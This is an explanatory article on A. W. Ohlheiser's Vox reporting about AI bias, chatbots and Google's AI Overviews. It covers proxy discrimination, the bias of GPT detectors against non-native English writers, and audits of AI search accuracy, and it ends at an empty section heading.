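# A. W. Ohlheiser's Vox reporting on chatbots and AI search

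## Ohlheiser's work at Vox and the AI products it covers

A. W. Ohlheiser is a technology journalist who has spent much of a career covering internet culture, including what people do online and how a platform's design shapes what they see and believe. Ohlheiser wrote for Vox, an American site that specializes in explaining the news, in the years when generative AI reached ordinary users. This software produces new text, images or sound from patterns learned in large collections of existing material. Most people encountered it either through chatbots, which are programs such as ChatGPT that answer in conversation, or through the AI-written summaries that Google began to place above its search results in 2024.

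### From internet culture to Vox

Ohlheiser covered religion and general news before technology. Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, lists a degree from Hampshire College in American studies, religion and creative writing, and a master's in religious studies and journalism from New York University. Ohlheiser's early jobs included US correspondent for The New Humanist, writer for Slate and staff writer at Atlantic Media, and Ohlheiser later covered internet culture and general assignments at The Washington Post. According to Roush (2023), in *Senior editor Ohlheiser departing MIT Tech Review*, Ohlheiser joined MIT Technology Review in March 2020, again to cover internet culture, and left as a senior editor in January 2023 to freelance. The trade notices don't cover later jobs, so the dates and title of the Vox job are unconfirmed, as is any post after it.

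Ohlheiser started at MIT Technology Review during the pandemic. Lundy (2023), in a journal article about health misinformation on TikTok, cites Ohlheiser's 2020 reporting on medical professionals who went viral there. TikTok's ranking system could show a doctor's video to people who had never looked for health information. AI search raises a similar problem, since a ranking system also strongly influences what trusting users read.

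In March 2023, at about the time Ohlheiser went freelance, Vox's parent company, Vox Media, retired its technology brand Recode and moved that coverage under the Vox name. Several writers covered technology for Vox, so Ohlheiser's AI articles can be identified only by their byline.

### The question-and-answer explainer

Ezra Klein, Melissa Bell and Matthew Yglesias founded Vox in 2014. In its author blurb at the publisher Hachette Book Group, Vox describes a world with "too much information and too little context". In a longer self-description that JMU Libraries reproduce, Vox says its staff of more than 100 journalists and subject specialists aims to make complex ideas accessible. That description lists artificial intelligence alongside the Supreme Court and meatless meat.

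Vox explainers often take the form of questions a reader might ask, each answered in a few paragraphs. *AI automated discrimination. Here's how to spot it*, a 2023 guide to AI bias that Vox produced with the newsroom Capital B, is a good example. Capital B's copy has no byline, so on its own it is evidence of the house format but not of Ohlheiser's prose. The first questions are what AI and algorithms are, how bias gets into a system, and whether the reader has already encountered it. The answer to the last begins, "Probably, yes." A later question turns from the bad news to whether anyone has a solution.

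An explainer is harder to write than it looks. It often has no single news event behind it, so a lot depends on whether the writer has guessed readers' questions and ordered them so that each answer prepares for the next. Definitions have to be short enough to remember. In the bias guide, an algorithm is basically a mathematical recipe, and AI is software that can learn, make decisions, complete tasks and solve problems. A computer scientist would find both definitions loose, but they are enough for a newcomer to keep reading. The writer also has to rely on other people's expertise and still commit to an answer. The guide quotes researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Hugging Face, draws on earlier work by MIT Technology Review and the Brookings Institution, and notes that experts disagree about remedies.

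Explainers also age badly, because readers keep finding them and using them for reference. The 2023 guide names Google Bard as a current chatbot, but Google renamed Bard the following February. The guide also describes AI answers in search as something Google and Microsoft were still working toward, which was fair in 2023 but out of date a year later.

### Vox Media's own stake

Vox reporters cover OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which is also a business partner of Vox's publisher, Vox Media. The two companies announced a content and product partnership on May 29, 2024. It lets OpenAI use Vox Media's journalism, including its archive, for ChatGPT's answers, and lets Vox Media build products with OpenAI's technology. Vox has since disclosed the agreement in notes on its AI stories.

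Such a deal cannot have softened the bias guide, which came out the year before, but a reader could reasonably wonder whether it softens later coverage. The financial pressure on later articles runs in more than one direction, because AI search also threatens the traffic publishers depend on. In Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025), NPR reported estimates by the data firm Similarweb that CNN's web traffic had fallen about 30% in a year, and Business Insider's and HuffPost's around 40%. NPR noted that many things affect traffic, but publishers blame much of the decline on Google's summaries. NPR also quoted Helen Havlak, publisher of The Verge, which at the time belonged to Vox Media and had the company's most visited homepage.

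So Vox Media had a commercial reason to be lenient toward OpenAI and another to be harsh toward Google. Neither is evidence that an editor acted on it. Such ties are common among news organizations. For example, WNYC's *Ask AI or just Google it?*, a May 2026 story about Google's search plans, ends with NPR's disclosure that Google gives it money.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a system trained on text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers. Rueffer (2025), writing for fellow students in a college newspaper, explains that ChatGPT is the product and the model is what the user chats with.

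The developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, called the training data, which is split into tokens (words or parts of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After many rounds, those numbers encode grammar, style and many facts, all mixed together. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good replies, because a model that only continued text might respond to a question with more questions.

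The second phase begins when somebody types something in. The model computes probabilities for the first token of a reply, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. If the question is $q$ and the reply consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the probability of the whole reply is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t \mid q, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

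Each factor measures how well a token fits everything before it, and no separate term measures whether the sentence is true. Truth affects the result only indirectly, to the extent that true continuations were more common in the training data or received better ratings afterwards. In University of Colorado Boulder's *5 burning questions about ChatGPT* (2023), a researcher named Acuña compares the process to the autofill in Google's search bar. The same article calls ChatGPT "a gifted liar", which is a little misleading because nothing in this mechanism requires an intention to deceive.

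Suppose someone asks whether the library in a small town opens on Sundays. The training data probably contained thousands of sentences about library hours but few or none about this library. The model can still easily predict a fluent reply, because replies to such questions are nearly always worded in much the same way. It may then give specific hours based on libraries in general. This is a hallucination, a false statement that a model produces without support from any source, and it looks exactly like a correct answer.

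Other errors come from the training data. It ends at some date, so the library may have changed its hours since. It may also be lopsided, which can lead to AI bias, the unfair treatment of some groups compared with others. Newer models contain far more information than those of 2022, and ChatGPT can now search the web before it replies. When it does, it works much more like the search products described next.

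### How an AI search answer differs

At the end of May 2024, Google explained how it produces AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, and sharply distinguished them from chatbots. A customized language model writes the summaries, but Google has connected it to its existing search ranking systems, so each summary is based on pages from Google's index and links to them. This is generally called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents relevant to a question and a model writes the answer from them.

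In the formula above, the retrieved pages are added to the question $q$. This changes the text that the reply has to fit but leaves the model's internal numbers as they were after training. If that text includes the library's own page, the correct hours become by far the most likely continuation. Retrieval therefore improves accuracy and gives the reader something to check, but the answer now depends on a series of steps, each of which can fail separately.

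| Step | What happens | How the library answer could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The system interprets the question and determines whether to show a summary at all | It matches the question to a town of the same name in another state |
| Retrieval | The ranking system selects pages from the index | The top page has last year's hours, or the only page on the subject is a joke |
| Summary | The language model writes an answer from the pages | "Closed Sundays in July" turns into "closed Sundays" |
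| Links | The answer appears with links to web pages | The linked page has the right hours, but the reader never opens it |

Google's own list of causes matches the first three rows fairly closely. Google blamed bad answers on misread queries, misread nuances in the language of web pages, and a shortage of good information. The notorious advice to eat rocks came from such a shortage, called a data void, in which a search topic has so little reliable material that jokes or junk can supply the answer.

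On this basis Google maintained that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other language-model products might. This claim is narrow, because a summary that faithfully repeats a joke from a source isn't a hallucination but still gives the user a false answer. Retrieval also doesn't eliminate hallucination. According to Wikipedia, summaries may contain invented material when people search for idioms that don't exist. This is roughly what one would expect, since no page can supply the meaning of a saying nobody has ever used, and a model that has to write something can still write a plausible definition.

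### From ChatGPT to the new search box

Chatbots and AI search started as separate products and have been merging since. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022. Zahn (2022), in *What is ChatGPT, the artificial intelligence text bot that went viral?*, reported that it had more than a million users in the first week. Its users had chosen to try a new and visibly experimental program, so they had some reason to be cautious.

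Google began similarly, announcing in May 2023 the Search Generative Experience, a trial of AI-written answers that users had to sign up for. On May 14, 2024, its head of search, Liz Reid, announced AI Overviews for everyone in the United States, in a blog post whose headline offered to "let Google do the searching for you". Metro Silicon Valley's *Pizza Glue and Rock Eaters* warned readers that the paragraph at the top of the page was not authoritative information they could trust. For readers, AI Overviews was probably the largest change in the sequence, because AI-written text now appeared unrequested where they were used to finding answers, under the name of a company they already relied on.

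AI Mode followed in 2025, and Google opened it to all US users that May. It responds to a search with a long AI-written answer and lets users ask follow-up questions. In July, Nolan (2025) reported in *Google's AI Overviews are cutting off the oxygen to the web* on Pew Research Center data about how AI Overviews were changing people's use of search results.

In May 2026 Google redesigned its search box, which had been a single plain line for about twenty-five years. The new box expands for long questions and accepts pictures, videos and files. Google also added standing tasks, such as a regular check for theater tickets or an alert when something goes on sale. In WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, Reid describes AI suggestions that go beyond autocomplete and help people put their question into words. AI therefore now influences the query as well as the summary. If a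 suggestion slightly changes the question, the search and summary can both work perfectly and still answer something the person did not mean to ask.

Reid told NPR that people want a mix of AI and the web. According to WNYC, Reid also said that longer, more natural questions show when somebody has moved from research to buying, and that "we can put better ads because we understand what that is". Sarah T. Roberts, who directs the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry at UCLA, objected that ordinary users could never see how Google ranked pages, and that AI makes the process even harder to see. The technology analyst Carolina Milanesi gave the example of someone who asks an AI agent to find Jordan sneakers. That person may have no way of knowing whether the agent chose a shop because it was the best one or because it had paid to be included.

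## Chatbots and bias: the 2023 guide to automated discrimination

A. W. Ohlheiser wrote *AI automated discrimination. Here's how to spot it*, a guide published in the June 2023 issue of Vox's The Highlight. Capital B's copy is unsigned, but Vox's contents list for the issue, preserved in a hobbyist's archive of news feeds (Daily-Dose, 2023), lists Ohlheiser as the author. The issue dealt with discrimination against Black Americans and grew partly out of work by University of Chicago researchers, led by Sendhil Mullainathan, who had compiled nearly fifty years of studies on the subject.

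Most of the guide's cases involve older systems, such as facial recognition and the risk scores that courts use, rather than chatbots. Ohlheiser argues that generative AI has inherited these systems' bias. In mid-2023, the case for worrying about ChatGPT therefore rested mainly on the explanation of how bias arises, and only slightly on evidence about ChatGPT itself.

### How bias gets into a system

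Ohlheiser starts with ordinary pattern-finding, quoting Sasha Luccioni, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, who explained that AI systems "will home in on the dominant patterns, whatever they are." If a system only has to predict which applicants a manager will hire, the manager's prejudices are as useful for this prediction as the applicants' skills. Ohlheiser lists three possible sources of such patterns: the training data, the task and the learning algorithm. The guide explains the training data in detail but never formally discusses the other two, although some of its later examples have more to do with the task than with the data.

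Skewed data is the simplest case. Developers train facial recognition on photographs, and if most of the photographs show white people, the system may work badly on everyone else. Captioning software may garble speech in a slight foreign accent if its training recordings don't include that accent. Developers can easily miss this, because a single accuracy figure averages over everybody. Suppose nine in ten test photos show white people, and the system gets 1% of those wrong but 20% of the rest. It is still right about 97% of the time. Training on more varied photos would help, and measuring a separate error rate for each group would show the problem.

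Bias from historical decisions is harder to deal with, because the data may be accurate. If a company hired few women for twenty years, its records correctly show that, and a system trained on them will tend to continue the pattern. Adding more records of the same kind only makes the system reproduce the pattern more precisely.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ohlheiser that the data behind criminal justice risk scores include false convictions and leave out people who commit crimes without getting caught. Communities with more police therefore look more criminal. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10% of the people in each of two neighborhoods commit an offense in a given year, and that the police catch half of the offenders in one and a fifth in the other. The records would show offending rates of 5% and 2%, and a model trained on them would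 rate residents of the first neighborhood as two and a half times as risky. The model would be predicting who will get caught, although the court wants to know who will commit a crime. Checking its predictions against the next year's arrests wouldn't expose the mistake, because the same policing produces those arrests.

The exam-monitoring software that schools adopted early in the pandemic has a similar flaw. Some programs failed to detect Black faces, which may well have been a data problem. But the programs also looked for supposed signs of cheating, so they could flag a neurodivergent student who paced during a test or one whose disability caused irregular eye movements. They also penalized students without a quiet, private room. More training video does little good if the software's definition of suspicious behavior includes things that disabled students ordinarily do.

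### Why a "blind" system can still discriminate

An employer might try to avoid all this by hiding gender from the system. Ohlheiser, drawing on a 2019 Brookings Institution report, warns that the system may pick up gender anyway from, for example, first names or a degree from a women's college. A feature that reveals an attribute the system wasn't given is called a proxy.

In a hypothetical example, a company considers 50 men and hires 30, and considers 50 women and hires 10. Twenty of the women attended a women's college. A developer deletes the gender column and trains a model on the one remaining fact, whether an applicant attended that college.

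| Applicants | Number | Hired | Actual hiring rate | Blind model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 30 | 60% | 45% |
| Women from the women's college | 20 | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| Other women | 30 | 6 | 20% | 45% |

The model can distinguish only two groups, so its best prediction for each is that group's past hiring rate:

$$P(\text{hired}\mid\text{women's college})=\frac{4}{20}=0.20$$

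$$P(\text{hired}\mid\text{other college})=\frac{30+6}{50+30}=\frac{36}{80}=0.45$$

The model has no information about applicants' gender, yet it scores graduates of the women's college 25 percentage points lower. The old managers hired 20% of the college's graduates and 20% of other women, so they weren't biased against the college itself. The gap comes entirely from the men among the other applicants. The model penalizes the college only because attending it indicates that an applicant is a woman.

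Blinding narrowed the gap between men and women from 40 points under the managers to 10 under the model, whose average prediction is 45% for men and 35% for women. But the harm now falls entirely on graduates of the women's college. If the company interviews everyone with a prediction above 40%, it will see all 50 men and all 30 of the other women, but none of these graduates, who previously had at least a one-in-five chance. The overall gap can also widen again if the developer adds first names and the model learns to separate men's from women's, because its predictions will then move toward the original 60% and 20%. Deleting the college would fix this small example, but real applications contain many possible proxies, and a degree may also give an employer legitimate information about an applicant.

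Human decision-makers may react similarly to missing information. Daily-Dose's copy of another Vox article, about rental housing, describes an experiment by the economists Marina Mileo Gorzig and Deborah Rho. They answered rental advertisements with fake emails under names chosen to sound Black, white or Somali. After Minneapolis restricted landlords' use of criminal, credit and eviction records, discrimination against Black and Somali applicants rose by more than ten percentage points relative to neighboring St. Paul. Landlords who lost the records may have begun to use race as a crude substitute. The economists could not tell which part of the law caused the change, and the council member who had led the push for the law doubted that they had analyzed how it works. Still, the result is a reason to measure what happens after decision-makers lose a piece of information, because the effect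 may not be the one intended.

### Travel tips, voice assistants and AI detectors

As an example of chatbot bias, Conitzer described a traveler asking which sights to see and which neighborhood to stay in. The answer, Conitzer said, "could have real business implications for real people." A chatbot's recommendations depend on what people have written about a city, so it may leave out a neighborhood that travel writers ignored or that newspapers mentioned mainly in crime reports. A travel writer can make the same omission, but a popular chatbot could repeat it to many more visitors. The prediction was plausible, but neither Conitzer nor Ohlheiser offered a test of it.

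Ohlheiser had stronger evidence about voice assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, which had already got people used to asking a machine for information in conversation. Speech recognition had a record of failing people who spoke English as a second language and of misunderstanding Black speakers. Some of them could stop using it, but Ohlheiser points out that this is much harder for disabled people who rely on voice control, so the same error rate can harm some users far more than others.

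In the third example, Ohlheiser reported that programs meant to detect ChatGPT's writing might wrongly flag the work of non-native English writers. The guide doesn't name the study behind this, but the description matches *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and, for comparison, on 88 essays by American eighth graders. People had written all the essays, so every "AI-generated" result was a false positive.

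On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays (about 56 of 91) and 5.19% of the American ones (four or five of 88). All seven detectors wrongly flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays. Only two of the 91 got past every detector, which matters to a student whose teacher tries several until one gives a positive result.

Liang and colleagues' explanation centers on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. It uses the same token probabilities with which a chatbot writes. For a text of $n$ tokens,

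$$\text{perplexity}=P(w_1,\dots,w_n)^{-1/n}$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10; at one in fifty, it is 50. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. But people writing in a second language, with a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar, also tend to choose probable words. Low perplexity is therefore a proxy, much like the women's college, and the detector penalizes writers for their first language without having any information about it.

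The two sets of essays differ in more than the writers' first language, because the writers were answering different questions and probably differed in age. Liang and colleagues partly dealt with this by changing the wording of the same essays. When they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell from 61.22% to 11.77%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the rate rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because the word choice changed while the topics and arguments presumably stayed much the same. The researchers also noticed an absurd consequence, which is that a student who wrote an essay unaided might need an AI tool to make it look human.

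The researchers found the same tendency among professionals. Among 1,574 papers accepted at a 2023 machine learning conference, abstracts by authors based in non-native English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after the researchers accounted for reviewers' ratings. The authors had submitted their papers before ChatGPT came out, so it can't have written the abstracts.

Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study and warned that the samples were small. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and detectors built on newer models might behave differently. The 61% figure therefore describes particular products in early 2023. It reappears in the lead author's thesis, Liang (2025), *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, but it comes from the same experiment on the same 91 essays, so it shouldn't count as a replication.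 Ohlheiser's wording, that detectors "might" flag these writers unfairly, was about right. The study does not measure bias in what chatbots write, so it supports the guide's larger claim about them only indirectly.

### Who should fix it

Ohlheiser ends the guide by disagreeing with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about how to remedy bias. Altman had told the news site Rest of World that AI models could become "a force to reduce bias in society, not reinforce it." He conceded that early systems had reinforced bias, but thought that developers could now tell a model they wanted it to be unbiased and that it was "pretty good at that." Ohlheiser objected that this means trusting the technology to fix itself, in a process its makers control.

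An instruction to ignore gender would accomplish nothing in the hiring example, since the model never had gender as an input. A large language model, unlike that simple model, can follow instructions, and it may well stop making openly prejudiced statements. But it might still rely on proxies, and Altman's remark includes no measurement of whether it does.

Ohlheiser left out a better argument for optimism. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, argue that discrimination can be enormously difficult to detect in human decisions, and that because algorithms are more specific, investigators can probe their decisions in additional ways. In the hiring example, an investigator could change only an applicant's college and run the model again. The same test wouldn't work on a manager, who would remember the first application. Mullainathan, whose research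 had helped prompt the Vox issue, is one of the paper's four authors.

But they wrote that algorithms as applied in 2020 could increase the risk of discrimination, and that the benefits would require changes to law and regulation. Their argument also fits a hiring score better than a chatbot, because a chatbot may word its answer differently each time. An investigator would have to repeat each question many times, changing only a name, as Gorzig and Rho did with their emails to landlords.

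Conitzer proposed auditing AI systems and making them more transparent, especially those that handle important decisions. The detector study is good evidence for auditing. Liang and colleagues found a large bias just by submitting essays and counting the verdicts, so an audit doesn't always require access to a system's inner workings. But the auditor does need permission to use the system, and a rejected job applicant can't run a hundred test résumés through an employer's private software. An audit of hiring software therefore usually requires someone to compel the employer to cooperate.

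New York City passed an ordinance on the use of AI in hiring in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023, the month after the guide came out. Ohlheiser doesn't mention it. According to the University of Richmond's blog, employers who use AI to screen applicants must tell them about it. They must also commission an independent bias audit every year if the AI replaces or substantially assists human discretion. The word "substantially" leaves employers some room to avoid the audit by arguing that their managers make the decisions.

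A basic audit of the invented company would compare the shares of men and women who get past the 40% cutoff. All of the men and 60% of the women do, so the auditor would spot the disparity even without knowing which proxy caused it. But the auditor needs to know everyone's gender to make the comparison, so a company that deletes this information in the hope of being fair makes discrimination harder to find. A good result on one comparison also doesn't show that the system is fair, because the same model might treat older applicants or some ethnic groups badly.

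Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the Guardian that companies would not regulate themselves without outside pressure and that "we need something better than just a profit motive." The New York ordinance partly supports this view, since the city had to require the audits. Fortune (2024) reported in March that legislators from California to Connecticut were debating seven state bills against AI discrimination across industries, and that people who study the problem thought the states were already behind. By one estimate in the same report, as many as 83% of employers used algorithms to help in hiring, while Pew Research polling showed that most Americans were unaware of such tools.

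Those figures also give reason to doubt the title's claim that the guide shows readers how to spot automated discrimination. A woman whom the invented company turns down sees only her own rejection. To see the pattern, she would need the totals, which the company holds. Ohlheiser's explanation can help readers understand what may have happened to them and what to demand from a legislator, but they usually can't use it to tell whether a particular decision was biased.

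### From medical paperwork to legal responsibility

More fundamentally, Luccioni questioned whether AI belonged in medical paperwork at all. Companies were promoting generative AI as a way to relieve overworked doctors of their notes, and Luccioni asked what would happen if ChatGPT wrote down the wrong prescription and the patient died. This objection is about error and would hold even if mistakes affected all patients equally, but bias makes the problem worse because some patients may be affected more than others. The Biden White House's list of examples included health care algorithms that discount the severity of certain diseases in Black Americans.

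Luccioni also complained that there was no way to hold anyone accountable for such mistakes, and that a company could launch a virtual therapist without any certification. Ohlheiser probably returned to accountability in May 2024, in connection with search. A post on the mailing list PRIVACY Forum (2024) links to a Vox article titled *You searched Google. The AI hallucinated an answer. Who's legally responsible?* but gives no byline. A screenshot of news results on Know Your Meme from the same period shows Ohlheiser's name with a headline about whether AI-written answers make a search engine a publisher. The two headlines most likely belong to the same article, but the attribution is unconfirmed.

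The web address of the Vox article refers to Section 230, the American law that generally shields websites from liability for what other people post on them. A search engine has a fairly clear claim to this protection when it links to someone else's false statement, but a weaker one when its own model wrote the statement. The person who wrote the mailing-list post opposed efforts to weaken Section 230 but did not want it to cover AI Overviews.

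On June 9, 2026, a Munich court ruled that Google can be liable under German law for false claims in its AI summaries, according to Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*. The decision can still be appealed. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcomed the ruling and noted that the court had rejected the defense that users can check the answers. Luccioni's complaint now looks somewhat less absolute than it did in 2023, at least for false statements. A biased hiring score is a different kind of wrong, and an applicant who never sees the score would still have trouble proving the bias.

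## Google's AI Overviews: the errors, the explanations and the later tests

Ohlheiser has no traceable Vox piece on AI search apart from the article on legal responsibility, which is probably Ohlheiser's. Adam Clark Estes covered Google's errors for Vox in *What, if anything, is AI search good for?*, published in June 2024, about a month after AI Overviews launched. Estes called AI search "a disaster" and doubted that it could ever replace ordinary search, because its flaws were so much a part of how it worked.

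### Glue, rocks and the letter K

In the best-known error, people asked Google how to keep cheese from falling off pizza, and the AI Overview suggested adding glue. The advice apparently came from a joke in an old Reddit thread. Estes presents this as a sign of how persistent hallucination is, although the model was repeating a source. Weeks later, The Verge's Elizabeth Lopatto reported that Google was still recommending glue.

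The advice to eat rocks came from a satirical article in The Onion. A company that makes geological software had republished the article on its website, where Google's system found it. According to Google, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread, and the satire was on one of the few websites that addressed the question. Because the page belonged to a real business in a relevant field, it might well have passed a check of the website's general reputation.

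The third error is harder to explain. Asked which African country begins with K, Google answered that none did, although Kenya does. Estes gives no cause, and Google's post about the errors doesn't mention the case. A data void seems unlikely, because the web is full of lists of African countries. Two other explanations are possible, but nobody has confirmed either. The system may have retrieved a page that contained the mistake, or the model may have made the mistake itself, since language models process text as tokens and can make mistakes on questions about individual letters.

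### Bad pages or bad judgment

In its defense, Google said there were "a very large number" of faked screenshots, including some showing dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. It attributed the real errors to misread text and data voids, and announced more than a dozen technical changes. These included better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire, and limits on forum posts where they could produce misleading advice.

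Google also said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts it had long shown above some results, but it didn't give the accuracy of either. It reported finding violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. Those violations involve harmful or obscene material, so the figure wouldn't include an ordinary error such as a wrong date.

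Chirag Shah, a professor of information science at the University of Washington, blamed the system itself, telling Estes that retrieval-augmented generation can't distinguish good sources from bad. Estes argues that people who search the web learn to recognize a junk page in a split second, and that AI search couldn't yet do this.

Google's explanation and Shah's are compatible, but Shah's goes further. A person searching for advice on eating rocks would have found the same shortage of serious pages but still recognized the joke. The data void explains why the satire ranked so high, but not why the model repeated it as advice. By limiting satire, Google in effect admitted that the system couldn't be relied on to detect it.

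Estes advised readers to treat an AI Overview as a starting point, like a Wikipedia article, and to check its sources. Yoon Kim, who researches language models at MIT, expected that hallucinations would never disappear but would become rare enough for the tools to be useful.

### The Oumi test

Nearly two years later, The New York Times had the AI start-up Oumi measure the error rate. The Decoder reported that Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions with short, checkable answers. Oumi ran one round in October 2025 and another in February 2026, after Google upgraded AI Overviews to its Gemini 3 model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to Search Engine Land. If each round used the full set of questions, wrong answers fell from about 650 to about 390, a change far too large to be due to chance.

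The links got worse, however. In October, 37% of the correct answers could not be verified from the pages that Google linked to, and by February this had risen to 56%. Combining the two results gives the share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable:

$$\text{October: } 0.85\times(1-0.37)\approx 0.54 \qquad \text{February: } 0.91\times(1-0.56)\approx 0.40$$

So a reader was more likely to get a right answer in February but less likely to get one that the linked pages confirmed. This is a problem for Estes's advice to check the sources. But the standard was strict. In the Times report, part of which appears in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, an answer counted as "ungrounded" if the linked websites did not completely support it, so one unsupported detail could be enough.

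Google said the study had "serious holes". Popular Science's *Study: Google's AI Overviews show millions of wrong answers every hour* (2026) quotes Google spokesperson Ned Adriance, who objected that most of the examples were "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do." According to Particle.news' *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers*, Google also pointed to problems in the benchmark, which OpenAI had built.

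Both objections have some force. Few people search for the sort of fact that goes into a benchmark, so the error rate for everyday questions may be higher or lower than 9%. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as a system improves. If the key were wrong on 3% of the questions and Google had answered all of those correctly, the true error rate would be 6%. Grading mistakes, by a person or an AI model, would have a similar effect. But the objections are less convincing against the change between October and February. Oumi used the same benchmark both times, so the benchmark's flaws can't easily explain why the links became less useful.

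The results of any such test are also partly random. Popular Science noted that a wrong answer may become right when somebody repeats the search, so a list of particular errors goes out of date quickly even if the overall error rate doesn't change.

### How many wrong answers an hour

Most of the coverage multiplied the error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year. That is about 571 million searches an hour, and a tenth of those is 57 million. Search Engine Land and Popular Science both reported tens of millions of wrong or questionable answers an hour. These estimates assume that every search shows an AI Overview, but most searches don't.

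Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gave a lower figure of up to 225 billion false summaries a year. At a 9% error rate, this implies that half of the five trillion annual searches show an AI Overview. Even that share looks too high. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found AI Overviews on 13.7% of the searches they ran, or 17.8% excluding sports searches, which made up just over half of the total and show them fairly rarely. Search Engine Journal reported data from the search analytics company Ahrefs showing AI Overviews on 44.1% of medical searches, more than double the overall rate, which must therefore have been below about 22%.

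| Share of searches with an AI Overview | Basis | Wrong answers an hour at a 9% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Assumption behind the headlines | 51 million |
| 50% | Implied by Chandler's figure | 26 million |
| 22% | Upper limit from the Ahrefs data | 11 million |
| 17.8% | Xu and colleagues, without sports | 9 million |
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, all searches | 7 million |

A reasonable estimate is therefore around 7 to 11 million an hour, or roughly 170 to 270 million a day. The hourly figure is still enormous, but it is at most about a fifth of the 57 million. The estimate also applies an error rate from benchmark questions to everything people type, so it could be much too high or much too low.

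The share of searches that show an AI Overview depends heavily on how people phrase them. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 64.7% of questions but only 9.5% of other searches. At those rates, nearly three-quarters of searches would have to be questions for half of all searches to show one. The share also changes over time. Aral and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 24,000 searches in 243 countries and found that AI answered 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and over 66% in 2025. In the same period, AI Overviews spread from 7 countries to 229.

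### Checking the answers against their sources

Xu and colleagues also compared AI Overviews with the pages they cite. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, their software collected trending searches in 19 categories from Google Trends. It ran each of the 55,393 searches in a fresh browser, so that earlier searches couldn't influence the results, and saved the 7,583 resulting AI Overviews and the text of the pages they cited. The researchers then used an AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the answers into 98,020 claims and judge whether the cited pages supported each one.

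The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 4.1% conflicted with at least one cited page, and 7.0% weren't in the text the researchers had retrieved. One AI Overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In another case, Google's answer offered Coachella tickets on a site called AXS, which none of the cited pages mentioned.

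The researchers tested the AI model they used to grade Google's. Two people judged a sample of 100 verdicts for themselves, and after they settled their disagreements, the model matched them on 98. Both mistakes favored Google. A bigger concern than the grader's accuracy is that the software didn't read posts on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, which made up 14.2% of the citations. Some of the missing claims may have come from those posts.

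The 11% figure is easy to misread. Popular Science, in a later guide to AI search, wrote that 11% of "results" lacked support, but the researchers were counting claims, and an AI Overview contains about 13 of them on average. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, the chance that an answer contained at least one would be

$$1-0.89^{13}\approx 0.78$$

They probably cluster in some answers, so the real share should be lower than 78% but well above 11%. This makes the audit easier to reconcile with Oumi's finding that about half of AI Overviews contained unsupported facts, though the two studies used very different questions.

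The audit checked whether the cited pages supported a claim, which is different from checking whether the claim was true. The advice to eat rocks would have passed the audit, because the cited page recommended it, but would have failed Oumi's accuracy test. A claim can also be true without appearing in the cited pages.

The evidence is mixed on Shah's complaint about judging sources. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 by combining expert and public ratings. The sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.645 for the ordinary results on the same page. Posts from social media and similar sites were about three times as common among the ordinary results, at 41.4%. Aral and colleagues, using earlier data and a coarser measure, had found that AI Overviews cited less credible sources than the ordinary results did. The newer result suggests that Google had become better at choosing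 reputable websites. Yet there was almost no correlation between source quality and whether the answer matched the sources ($r\approx0.045$), so better websites alone probably won't fix the unsupported claims. A website's rating is also a poor guide to whether a particular page on it is a joke.

These problems matter most in health. Google removed some health-related AI Overviews after a Guardian investigation. Gizmodo gave the example of a person with liver disease who might delay follow-up care after reading an AI-written definition of a normal result. Google replied that its clinicians had found many of the disputed answers accurate and supported by high-quality websites, and that it was working on answers that lacked context. eMarketer's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* reported an Annenberg survey in which 55% of respondents considered AI Overviews somewhat reliable on health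 and only 8% considered them very reliable.

### Fewer clicks

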